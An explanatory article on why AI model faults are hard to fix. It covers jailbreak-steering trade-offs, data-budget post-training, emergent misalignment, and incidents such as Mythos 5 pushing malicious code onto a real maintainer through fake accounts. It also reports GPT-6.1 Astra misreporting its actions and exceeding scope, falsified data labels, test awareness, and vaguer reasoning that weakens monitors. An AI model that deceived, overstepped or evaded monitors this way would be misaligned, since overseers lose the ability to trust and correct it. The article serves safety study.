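In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) measured both sides of this trade-off using jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give help it should refuse. They began with 27,870 prompts from 37 public datasets, kept 15,314 after checking them by hand, and ran these on eight open models. A classifier called WildGuard picked out 6,380 replies that were unsafe and answered the request. Another model ranked these by harmfulness by comparing them in pairs. The researchers then reviewed the 200 most harmful replies from each of the eight models and kept 50 per model. Each of the resulting 400 cases is a failure that a particular model produced and that engineers can try to fix.

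The researchers then built a neighbourhood of 29 prompts around each failure. Nineteen express the same harmful intent differently, using paraphrases, translations into French and Spanish, odd punctuation or misspellings. Five keep the structure of the original request but ask for something harmless, and five use its alarming words in a harmless question. The correction score is the percentage of harmful prompts, including the original, that the model refuses after the fix. The preservation score is the percentage of harmless neighbours that it doesn't refuse.

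Canesse and colleagues tested four versions of activation steering, all meant to push the model towards refusal. AST pushes equally hard on every prompt. CAST pushes only when the model's internal activity matches a certain pattern. AdaSteer adjusts the strength of the push according to a signal of harmfulness, and AlphaSteer learns where to push under a constraint meant to protect ordinary use. For each of four small models, the table gives the correction score followed by the preservation score. The last column gives the models' average change on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects.

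| Method | Qwen 3B | Mistral 7B | Llama 8B | Gemma 4B | MMLU change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 40.1 / 98.6 | 32.2 / 99.2 | 31.2 / 97.1 | 18.2 / 98.8 | – |
| AlphaSteer | 92.5 / 94.2 | 73.2 / 95.8 | 87.7 / 73.8 | 65.8 / 94.8 | −7.0 |
| AdaSteer | 87.9 / 84.4 | 77.2 / 96.0 | 88.5 / 65.3 | 87.6 / 86.7 | −6.0 |
| AST | 95.6 / 66.8 | 89.9 / 63.2 | 88.4 / 47.8 | 87.1 / 28.4 | −16.5 |
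| CAST | 82.5 / 82.4 | 67.5 / 91.4 | 81.5 / 70.8 | 58.5 / 76.8 | −1.3 |

AST made Gemma refuse more than 70% of the harmless neighbours, a side effect that its correction scores on harmful prompts don't show. Those scores are the highest on two models and within a point of the best on the other two. AdaSteer corrected slightly more harmful prompts on Gemma, which still answered 86.7% of the harmless ones.

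Over-correction also takes different forms. With AlphaSteer, Llama still answered most harmless prompts that contained alarming words, but often refused harmless prompts that had the same structure as a dangerous request. With CAST, Gemma had more trouble with alarming words than with structure. A test set with only one of these kinds of harmless prompt would have missed one of the problems.

The preservation score passes any reply that isn't a refusal, even a confused or useless one. WildGuard also makes mistakes, though it agreed with the majority of three human judges on 92.6% of a sample of 202 replies. All the models in the main comparison are small. Canesse and colleagues didn't test what happens when a team accumulates fixes for many different faults, which they name as the next problem to study.

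A correction can make a model safer without making it more cautious in general, even though these steering methods involve a trade-off. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handled unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refused fewer harmless ones. A new model can improve on both because engineers have more freedom when training it than when steering a finished one. In the invented example, they could add museum questions to the training data, so the model learns to base refusals more on harmful intent than on weapon words.

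### Loss of unrelated skills

A fix can leave harmless neighbours mostly intact and still damage less related behaviour. AdaSteer preserved 96.0% of harmless neighbours on Mistral but lowered the model's MMLU score by 11.85 points. With CAST on Llama, the damage was local. MMLU fell by only 0.07 points, but the share of harmless neighbours that the model answered fell by 26.3 points. CAST had the smallest average MMLU loss of the four methods, yet it did worse than AlphaSteer on both local scores in all four models. A team that tested for regressions only with MMLU would therefore have chosen CAST, the wrong method for this job.

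Whether a skill has declined can depend on how testers measure it. *Beyond Learning* (Yoon, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) compared Microsoft's Phi-3 with its successor, Phi-3.5, on 50 maths questions. With answers limited to 128 tokens (words or pieces of words), the older model got 30% right and the newer one 16%. With a limit of 512 tokens, the newer model was ahead, 40% to 36%. The 14-point gap is only seven answers, so the study is weak evidence about Phi itself. But it shows that the same update could look worse to a customer who needs short answers and better to one who allows long ones.

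Yoon and colleagues also tried to restore the lost skill by copying parts of the older model into the newer one. At 128 tokens, copying 64 components raised the newer model's score from 16% to 26%. They tried several numbers of components and reported the best score, using the same 50 questions throughout, so the gain would probably be smaller on new questions.

### A fixed data budget at Huawei

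Training data also connects behaviours, because a team can usually use only a fixed amount of it, so adding examples for one behaviour leaves less room for others. Rajbahadur, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2026) describe this problem in *LLM Post-Training as Brownfield Maintenance*, based on work at Huawei, the Chinese technology company, with Queen's University in Canada. "Brownfield" is a builder's term for a site that already has something on it. The team had to improve the programming ability of a deployed model, TuringThinker-7B, without making it worse at other things.

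The code-related part of the post-training data held roughly 650,000 examples. The team could replace at most 2% of them, about 13,000, so each new example had to be more useful than the one it replaced. The team accepted a new version only if it improved on two programming benchmarks, CodeForces and LiveCodeBench v6, and lost no more than one point on each of two sets of maths problems, AIME and MATH.

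To find programming problems that the model reliably failed, the team first ran it on the 65 CodeForces tasks three times, with three attempts per task in each run, and kept the 43 tasks it failed on all nine attempts. A second model labelled the concepts behind those failures, such as dynamic programming, and a third wrote new problems on the same concepts. Removing duplicates and poor problems reduced 41,280 candidates to 4,064. A stronger "teacher" model then made up to four attempts to solve each one.

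At first this produced only 3,412 usable solutions, and the teacher solved fewer than half the problems. Some problems had example tests that contradicted their instructions, so the team regenerated the tests. On others the teacher kept re-checking the rules and never wrote a program, so the team gave it a short list of the rules. With the same number of attempts, the teacher then produced 9,697 usable solutions and used 28% fewer tokens per attempt. But "usable" means only that the text parses as valid Python. The team didn't have the resources to run every program, so some solutions may be wrong.

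Huawei shipped all 9,697 examples, about 1.5% of the code data. For a controlled comparison, the researchers used only 3,412 of them, the same number as in the first attempt. They removed an equal number of old examples, taking out only duplicates and alternative answers so that every old problem stayed in the data. They trained one model on each version of the data and ran it 16 times on each programming benchmark.

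| Benchmark | Without the patch | With the patch | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeForces, one attempt | 12.60% (6.92–18.94) | 15.19% (8.75–22.40) | +2.59 |
| LiveCodeBench v6, one attempt | 42.64% (36.36–48.93) | 48.75% (42.61–54.86) | +6.11 |
| AIME | 53.33% | 57.78% | +4.45 |
| MATH | 93.33% | 93.00% | −0.33 |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, which overlap a great deal because the benchmarks are small and some tasks are much harder than others. Comparing the two models task by task removes most of the variation due to task difficulty, and the intervals for both programming gains then exclude zero. With three attempts per task, the gains were 3.11 points on CodeForces and 8.05 on LiveCodeBench. The LiveCodeBench result is more convincing because the team had not used that benchmark to find failures.

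The 16 runs were repeated tests of one trained model, so they show how much its answers vary from run to run, but not how much the result would vary if Huawei trained it again on the same data. The check for regressions was weaker still, because the team ran each maths test only three times. If they used a normal year's AIME, which has 30 questions, one answer out of 90 is worth 1.1 points, which is already more than the one-point limit.

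The effect of the new data also seemed to depend on what it replaced. When the researchers added the 3,412 solutions from the first attempt to the existing data, the model scored 43.75% on LiveCodeBench, only slightly above its 42.64% without them. When the same solutions replaced old duplicates, it scored 47.18%. Each version was trained only once, so chance could account for some of the difference, but the result fits the team's general point that a dataset's value depends on the data it is combined with.

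### Good changes that fail in combination

Rajbahadur and colleagues write that the hardest failures came when they combined components, such as data sources, filters and teacher models, that had looked strong alone. They report this from experience and give no experiment to demonstrate it, but it matches OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update, whose parts had each looked beneficial.

Testing every combination would catch such failures, but the number of combinations grows too fast. Suppose a team has five decisions to make, such as which data source, filter and mixing proportion to use, with three options for each. That gives

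3⁵ = 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243 configurations.

Five decisions with three options each give 243 combinations, and each combination needs its own training run. If the team then tested each model as thoroughly as Huawei did, with 16 runs on each of 240 programming tasks, it would have to generate and check 243 × 16 × 240 = 933,120 programs. A sixth decision with three options would triple both the training runs and the programs.

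Teams therefore test far fewer configurations. Eleven training runs cover the current version and each change on its own, and another 40 would cover every pair of changes. The other 192 configurations combine three or more changes, so these runs would miss a fault that appears only when three changes are combined. Rajbahadur and colleagues suggest borrowing fractional factorial designs from statistics, in which researchers run a chosen subset of configurations and use it to estimate the effect of each decision. For this example, 27 runs could be enough. But such a design saves runs by assuming that most interactions between decisions are small, and a team worried about combined failures can't be sure of that.

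### Narrow training that causes broad misbehaviour

Training a model on one narrow subject can change its behaviour in many others. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which the user asked for ordinary code and the example answer contained a security flaw without mentioning it. They then asked the model open questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. For example, the trained model praised the idea of AI ruling over people and recommended something dangerous to a bored user.

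The insecure code alone did not produce this effect. The researchers trained another model on the same answers but changed the requests, so that the user asked for insecure code for a security class. This model stayed well behaved. The original examples apparently taught the first model that the assistant deceives people who trust it, and it applied this far beyond programming.

Later work at OpenAI supports this explanation. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identified a pattern of internal activity associated with morally dubious characters in the pre-training text. Training on bad answers in one narrow area strengthened the pattern, and steering the model away from it reduced the misbehaviour. In terms of the earlier calculation, learning to write insecure code and learning to give cruel advice move the weights in similar directions.

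This link between behaviours can also help engineers. In the same study, OpenAI's researchers took a model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and trained it on harmless examples. After about 120 of them, it gave no misaligned answers on their test. The examples did not have to come from the subject that had caused the problem. A small amount of training on a narrow set of examples can therefore sometimes correct a fault that affects many behaviours.

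Noticing the fault takes the most effort. Huawei's gate consisted of programming and maths tests, which would be unlikely to reveal that a model had started giving malicious personal advice. Betley and colleagues also trained a version that looked normal unless a particular trigger appeared in the prompt. If a model passes a test after 120 corrective examples, the result is therefore good evidence about how it handles the kinds of question in the test, but much weaker evidence about how it handles other kinds.

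### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because an improvement in one behaviour came with regressions in others. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that drew on an interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. The new model was less likely to stop short when a task became difficult, but it was not always honest with users about which actions it had taken. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services when that might be unsafe.

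Jain said that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within its authorised scope and how it reported its actions (Kanchwala, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). OpenAI said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (quoted in CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, 2026).

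Jain described the difficulty as a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding laziness "even when it hits friction". These goals could conflict when, for example, an agent meets a locked folder. If it stops to ask, it may seem lazy to a user who wanted the job finished, but if it gets around the lock, it may open a folder that was private. Rewarding finished tasks encourages the agent to get around the lock unless another signal penalises doing so. The dishonest reporting is harder to explain this way, though a reward based on the agent's own account of its work could encourage it to leave out problems. These causes are plausible but not established. To test them, OpenAI would have to train the model with and without the changes aimed at laziness and compare the results.

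OpenAI handled this case better than the GPT-4o update because it found the faults through its own testing and acted before the public had the model. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) credits the company for this but argues that a private company should not make such decisions.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in two versions, Astra and Sol. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promotes better professional work, coding and computer use, with fewer tokens per task. OpenAI published the accompanying safety document, *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), on 17 November, and Mowshowitz (2026) reviews its main findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. On most alignment evaluations, both models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra, but they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. OpenAI also found that they had become easier to jailbreak,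 and it adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse, but Mowshowitz says this solved only part of the problem.

These comparisons are with GPT-6 Astra, the last released version, not with the cancelled GPT-6.1. They show that GPT-6.2 was good enough for OpenAI to release, but not how much of GPT-6.1's dishonesty OpenAI had removed. Leaving obstacles out of a report resembles the fault that contributed to GPT-6.1's cancellation, so OpenAI probably reduced that fault without eliminating it. Mowshowitz is more pessimistic. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested, and Mowshowitz argues that similar scores on increasingly misleading tests mean OpenAI is losing ground.

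## Why do the errors that remain get harder to find?

People often use the word "subtle" for faults that survive several rounds of correction, which can involve four different problems. A fault may cause failures so rarely that few testers see one. Its failures may look like good answers. Engineers may see the failures but not know what in the training produced them. Or the tests in use may be unable to reveal the fault. These problems need different remedies. For example, running a test ten times as often helps find rare failures but not faults that the test cannot reveal.

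### Rare and inconsistent failures

Teams tend to fix common faults first, so the failures that remain are rarer. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, gave OpenAI's models a simulated research task and checked whether they falsified any data labels. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100 runs. Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, did so in 17 of 10,000, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document OpenAI published with the model. At that rate, a test of only 100 runs would most likely have missed the fault in Astra.

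A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so it can also fail on a question once and answer it correctly the next time. An engineer who repeats the prompt from a complaint may get a good reply. For the same reason, one good reply after a fix is weak evidence that the fix worked.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this inconsistency with 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as one asking how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four close variants. The best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single attempt, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently, over repeated attempts and across a whole family. These five could solve every family if given several tries, so they had the ability but did not use it reliably.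 Across all 18 models, the gap between succeeding within several tries and succeeding every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

Small error rates add up quickly under such a standard. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors fall at random, it gets four answers in a row right only 0.97⁴ ≈ 89% of the time.

These rates overstate how often the models fail at easy tasks in general, because the researchers kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less there than with text, a pattern that could help engineers.

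Engineers can correct a failure more easily if the model makes the same mistake every time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, measured how much of a model's error is systematic and how much is random. They usually sampled at least 30 answers to each question and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the part that repeats, because the model's typical answer is wrong. Variance is the scatter around the typical answer. The researchers define error-incoherence as the share of the error that comes from scatter:

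error-incoherence = variance / error.

In an invented example, an older model has an error of 0.40, with 0.30 from bias and 0.10 from variance, so its incoherence (the share of error from variance) is 25%. A newer model has an error of 0.10, with 0.04 from bias and 0.06 from variance, so its incoherence is 60%. The newer model has less of both kinds of error, but most of its remaining error comes from variance.

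In the experiments, models became more incoherent as they reasoned for longer or took more actions, on tasks ranging from science questions to software repair. This also held when the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, so question difficulty doesn't fully explain it. The effect of model size was less clear. In the Qwen3 family, larger models were more consistent on easy questions and tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. Combining several attempts reduced the variation.

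The commercial models in the study, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, are now several generations old, so the trends in the results are more useful than the exact figures. If those trends still hold, engineers working on long tasks will face many failures that have no single wrong answer to train against.

### Errors that look right

Training on human approval can produce errors that people fail to notice. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect people's ratings of a model's answers, train a second model to predict those ratings, and use its predictions as the reward for training the first. If raters approve of some wrong answers, training rewards those answers too and makes them more common. Obvious mistakes get low scores and become rarer, so more of the mistakes that remain are convincing ones.

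Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). Thirty-five people judged answers to questions about long passages, and ten students judged computer programs. The judges had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, and the students could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements and did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF. The researchers sampled 250 questions for each task.

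For the passages, they trained one model on ratings of similar answers and another on general preferences between chatbots. For the programs, they had too few human ratings, so the reward signal was an automatic check of whether a program passed the two simplest tests available. They chose two because the students in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

| Task and reward signal | Rise in human approval (points) | Judges' error rate, before and after RLHF | Rise in share of wrong answers approved (points) |
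|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, ratings of similar answers | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 24.1 |
| Passages, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 23.5 |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 18.3 |

The answers were hardly more correct after training. The models that answered questions about passages had learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and passed the judges' tests despite being partly wrong.

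The researchers also failed to detect these unintended errors with a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input. The probe did no better than chance, although in earlier work it had detected intentionally flawed code almost perfectly. A team that tests its detection tools only on deliberately planted faults could therefore trust them too much.

The experiment used small models from 2023 and gave the judges little time, so its percentages do not apply to today's chatbots. Developers also now use more reward signals based on direct checks of correctness. These reduce the problem in mathematics and programming, but much less in areas such as personal advice, where no program can check the answer.

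More recent tests use AI monitors instead of human judges. OpenAI gave models coding tasks that they could complete only by breaking a rule, and asked a monitor to spot the rule-breaking from the model's written reasoning. When the reasoning was short, the monitor did worse on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol. This was mostly because of the monitor's threshold for flagging a violation, but Astra also described its workarounds in vaguer and more innocent terms. OpenAI does not regard this as clear evidence of deliberate concealment. Whether deliberate or not, such descriptions make a rule violation look like ordinary work to a reviewer.

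### Tracing a fault to its cause: OpenAI's goblins

Engineers can struggle to trace even an obvious fault. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors more and more often. No evaluation score dropped, and a single "little goblin" in a reply seemed harmless. OpenAI spent months finding the cause, according to its *Where the goblins came from* (2026).

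The first clear sign came in November 2025, when OpenAI began checking for verbal habits after users complained that GPT-5.1 was too familiar in conversation. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch of GPT-5.1, and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but these increases did not seem especially alarming at the time.

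With GPT-5.4, staff and users noticed a larger increase, and a second investigation found where the goblins were concentrated. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one option, "Nerdy", had a system prompt that asked for playful language. Nerdy produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all the mentions of goblins. Per response, that is roughly 80 times the rate of the other settings combined:

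(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78.

The playful prompt explained part of this, but not why the habit had grown from one model to the next. OpenAI suspected that its training was the cause. The engineers used Codex, the company's coding agent, to compare outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither word. The reward signal for the Nerdy personality, which was meant to reward only a playful style, stood out. It tended to score the outputs with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets that the engineers checked.

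But users also saw goblins when they weren't using the Nerdy personality. OpenAI tracked the creature words during training and found that they increased by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt. The reward applied only when the prompt was present, but the habit it encouraged had spread to responses without the prompt.

Training the model on its own writing probably made the spread of creature words worse. Reinforcement learning had made these words more common in the model's outputs, and OpenAI used some of those outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which taught the model the habit again. By then the examples no longer depended on the original reward. When engineers searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, they found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

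OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words from the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It used the words more often than GPT-5.4, even though it never had a Nerdy setting, and employees noticed as soon as they tested it in Codex. OpenAI added an instruction against the words to Codex as a quick patch, but the fault was already in the weights.

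OpenAI's explanation is well supported, though its account does not report a training run that removed only the Nerdy reward. This fault was easier to find than most because engineers could detect it by counting words. A slight tendency to give overconfident medical advice could spread through the same loop, but engineers could not detect it by searching for particular words.

### Faults that the tests cannot reveal

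If a team fixes only the faults its tests detect, a growing share of the remaining faults will be ones the tests miss. Suppose a model has 100 faults, of which the tests can reveal 80, and in each round the team fixes half of the faults that the tests can still reveal. After three rounds, 10 of those 80 remain, along with all 20 that the tests can't reveal. Judging by its tests, the team would conclude that it had removed 87.5% of the faults, but it has removed only 70%. Although no individual fault has become harder to detect, the tests can't reveal two-thirds of those that remain, up from one-fifth at the start.

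Training directly against a test selects even more strongly for errors that the test misses. If developers lower a model's reward whenever a detector raises an alarm, the model can earn the same higher reward by stopping the bad behaviour or by continuing it in a form that the detector misses. Developers can protect a test from this by using it only to check the finished model.

A model may also behave well because it recognises that it is in a test. Let r be the share of tests that the model recognises, f₁ its failure rate in those tests, and f₀ its failure rate in the others. The measured failure rate is

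f = r × f₁ + (1 − r) × f₀.

Suppose a model never fails when it recognises a test, and fails 20% of the time otherwise. If it recognises 10% of the tests, the measured failure rate is 18%. If a later version recognises 80%, the measured rate falls to 4%, although the model still fails 20% of the time when it doesn't recognise a test.

### The Mythos 5 incident

An incident in July 2026 shows how much the form of a test can matter. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organisation, was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Mythos 5 by having it try to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had allowed internet access, and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment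 of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that the attempt caused no real-world harm.

The model had called the people it was attacking "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines whether this belief explained the attack. During a long task, the software around a model regularly replaces its record of earlier work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, and that the model was on the real internet.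 They then let the model continue with simulated tools, or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every run, even with all 16 additions. After the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs. A test consisting only of questions would therefore have passed a model that went on to attack. Six of the seven models in this experiment showed a similar gap between answers and actions, though for three of them the gap was clear only with some wordings of the question.

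Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons for believing that the maintainer was not real. For example, it concluded that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but human programmers use such files too. The researchers listed 15 types of invalid argument, and every one they observed supported the conclusion that let the model carry on. They call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training had favoured finishing tasks, but they lacked the information about Anthropic's training needed to trace the cause. Such reasoning can also mislead a monitor. In a similar incident at Anthropic, the company's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning appeared to justify its actions.

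These failures were more systematic than Hägele and colleagues' results would suggest for such a long task. This may be partly because every run began just before an attack the model had already planned, which made the same outcome more likely.

To see how common the behaviour was, UK AISI's researchers built 100 other simulated hacking challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs. Two later Anthropic models, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, did so in 0.3% and 0%. But the newer models also raised the possibility of an alignment test far more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues could not determine how much of the drop came from better alignment and how much from better recognition of tests.

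Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is, because a model that correctly recognizes its targets as fake may attack them when it would have left real people alone. The researchers still advise evaluators to treat such attacks as important evidence, because Mythos 5 had described real people as simulated and attacked them.

### Less informative reasoning in GPT-6 Astra

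UK AISI's researchers relied heavily on the models' chains of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before it answers or acts. This evidence became weaker with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI tested this by having a monitor read a model's reasoning and answer a question about what the model had done, such as whether a hint in the prompt had influenced its answer. The monitor did worse with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths of reasoning.

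Astra mostly just wrote shorter reasoning, which often left out the evidence the monitor needed and was sometimes almost empty. The gap narrowed when Astra wrote at length but did not close in every test. In two tests, a change to the prompt had shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave a plausible explanation that did not mention the change.

Errors may get harder to find partly because models become more capable. A model that can solve a problem without writing down the steps leaves less for anyone to check, and Astra can do far more without written reasoning than earlier models could. Astra is also better at controlling what its written reasoning looks like, which makes that reasoning less reliable evidence of how it reached its answer. In OpenAI's tests, when the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed users' instructions about it 60.9% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol did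 so only 16.1% of the time, and the older GPT-5.5 almost never (1.7%).

OpenAI has not found the cause of this increase in control. It is fairly confident that it did not put significant direct pressure on the written reasoning during training, and it has largely ruled out changes to the model's architecture as the cause. The control grew during reinforcement learning, alongside the ability to work without written reasoning, but this does not show that one caused the other.

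A monitor that had access only to actions and final answers did better with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol, partly because in some tests Astra's answers more often mentioned what had influenced them. But a monitor that had access to everything, including the reasoning, generally did worse with Astra.

### Evidence that Astra is better aligned

Astra still behaved better than its predecessor on most of OpenAI's alignment tests. The table shows how often each model misbehaved.

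| Behaviour tested | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get around a safety monitor's refusal | 5% | 0% |
| Looked for another way past a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked an off-limits system during a very hard hacking task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Followed improper instructions left on a message board | 52% | 0% |
| Caused an unintended outcome in simulated office work, with the usual rules on asking permission | 8.0% | 3.0% |
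| Received a serious misconduct flag in simulated coding work | 0.135% | 0.063% |

OpenAI built the first two tests after Astra had finished training, so it could not have trained the model to pass them. That makes it less likely that Astra had only learned to pass particular tests. The coding comparison covered 54,218 tasks based on real work by OpenAI employees, which makes it more realistic than the others. Astra did worse in one category of that comparison, where it was flagged more often for searching for passwords and other credentials.

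Test awareness does not fully explain the improvement either. In the simulated coding work, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI left out tasks on which either model had shown such awareness, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags. The main weakness of this check is that it finds only awareness that a model writes down, and Astra writes down less. Apollo Research found written signs of test awareness in 50.6% of Astra's samples at the highest reasoning setting. It concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it had measured were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

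The two models' ranking was reversed in UK AISI's hacking challenges, where Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. But Astra's output described its tool results as made up in 89% of runs, compared with 24% for Sol, so it may have attacked more often because it had identified the targets as fake. Clear instructions also made a large difference in UK AISI's earlier tests of Astra, where such behaviour appeared in 60 of 499 runs when the task did not mention internet access and in 2 of 500 when the task more explicitly ruled it out. Together, the results suggest that Astra respects explicit limits better than its predecessor, but it is less certain that this holds for unstated limits.

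Better tools can also make old faults easier to find. OpenAI developed new ways to search training data and compare reward signals during the goblin investigation, so a similar habit should take less time to trace. After discovering that its models had reached the internet during cybersecurity tests built by a partner organisation, Anthropic searched its records for more cases. It first scanned for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts this flagged. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others of similar severity. People could not have read that many transcripts, but the method depended on knowing what to look for.

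### Correcting the tests

Tests also have faults that teams have to correct. OpenAI published Astra's system card on 3 September 2026 and revised the testing sections several times in the next three weeks. On 9 September it clarified which alignment tests it had built after training, and added that a test without failures does not show that a model is reliable in other settings. The same day it rewrote its account of how often models reason about being graded or monitored, and removed a confusing chart. On 22 September it replaced Astra's scores on a set of medical questions because it had run the test with the wrong configuration. It also updated some of the alignment tests and published new results for Astra.

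An apparent fault in a model can turn out to be a fault in the test. In one of OpenAI's monitoring tests, the monitor had to judge whether a model had done something that required the user's permission. When staff read the cases the monitor seemed to have missed, they found that most were disagreements between the monitor and the grading program, for example about which file operations needed permission.

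Tests also become less useful as models improve. OpenAI dropped two older tests of prompt injection, an attempt to take control of a model through text from an outside source, because recent models passed almost every case. A test can also stop working because a model recognises it. Järviniemi and colleagues left Astra out of their replay of the Mythos 5 incident because it was too aware of the simulation for them to trust the results. They are now trying to make their simulations more realistic.

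## How much testing does each gain in reliability take?

Making failures ten times rarer usually takes about ten times as much exposure (the number of uses or tests in which a fault could have shown up), but it doesn't take ten times as many repairs. Both results come from research on ordinary software in the 1980s and 1990s, and a short calculation explains them.

### An upper limit on the failure rate

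Suppose that a fault causes a failure in a share r of uses, and that engineers remove it as soon as it does. The chance that it survives t uses is (1 − r)^t, which for small r is very close to e^(−rt), where e ≈ 2.718. Only a surviving fault can cause more failures, so its expected contribution to the failure rate after t uses is

r × e^(−rt).

After a million uses, engineers have almost certainly removed a fault that causes a failure once in 1,000 uses. A fault that causes one once in a billion uses is almost certainly still there, but it hardly matters. The worst case lies in between, at r = 1/t, where the contribution is 1/(et). No single fault can contribute more than this, whatever its rate, so N faults together give

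failure rate ≤ N / (et).

With 1,000 faults, the failure rate is guaranteed to be at most about one in 2,700 uses after a million uses, and one in 27,000 after ten million. This guarantee applies to the average over many such systems, so a particular system can fail more often.

Bishop and Bloomfield derived this limit in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction* (1996) and compared it with real failure records. In one experiment on a set of three programs with 31 known faults, most of the times between failures were longer than the minimum the limit guarantees. The one that fell far short came from a fault that an earlier correction had introduced. In a family of telephone exchanges, the average time between failures was sometimes more than ten times the guaranteed minimum. It fell back late in the record, apparently because new sites were using the exchanges in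 new ways.

The formula needs an estimate of N, the number of faults, which engineers can estimate for ordinary software from the length of the code. Ladkin (2005), in *Taking Software Seriously*, put good practice at fewer than one fault per thousand lines. A language model's faults are not in lines of code, so how the limit falls as t grows is more useful than any exact figure.

### The k/t law and IBM's failure records

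The limit is too pessimistic for most large systems because it assumes that every fault has the same, worst possible failure rate, whereas real faults range from common to extremely rare. Brady, Anderson and Ball (1999), in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*, showed that with such a mix of faults, a large system's failure rate is close to k/t over a wide range of t, where k is a constant that depends on the system's initial quality and the scope of the testing.

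To see why, sort the faults into tenfold bands by failure rate, and suppose that each band holds the same number. After t uses, engineers have removed the faults with rates well above 1/t, and those with rates well below it seldom cause failures. Most failures therefore come from faults with rates near 1/t. Ten times as much testing clears roughly one more band and leaves faults that fail a tenth as often. In symbols, there are (k/r)dr faults with rates between r and r + dr, so the total failure rate is

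∫ r × (k/r) × e^(−rt) dr ≈ k/t.

Each failure leads to one repair, so the number of faults that engineers remove between t and 10t uses is

∫ (k/s) ds = k × ln 10 ≈ 2.3k,

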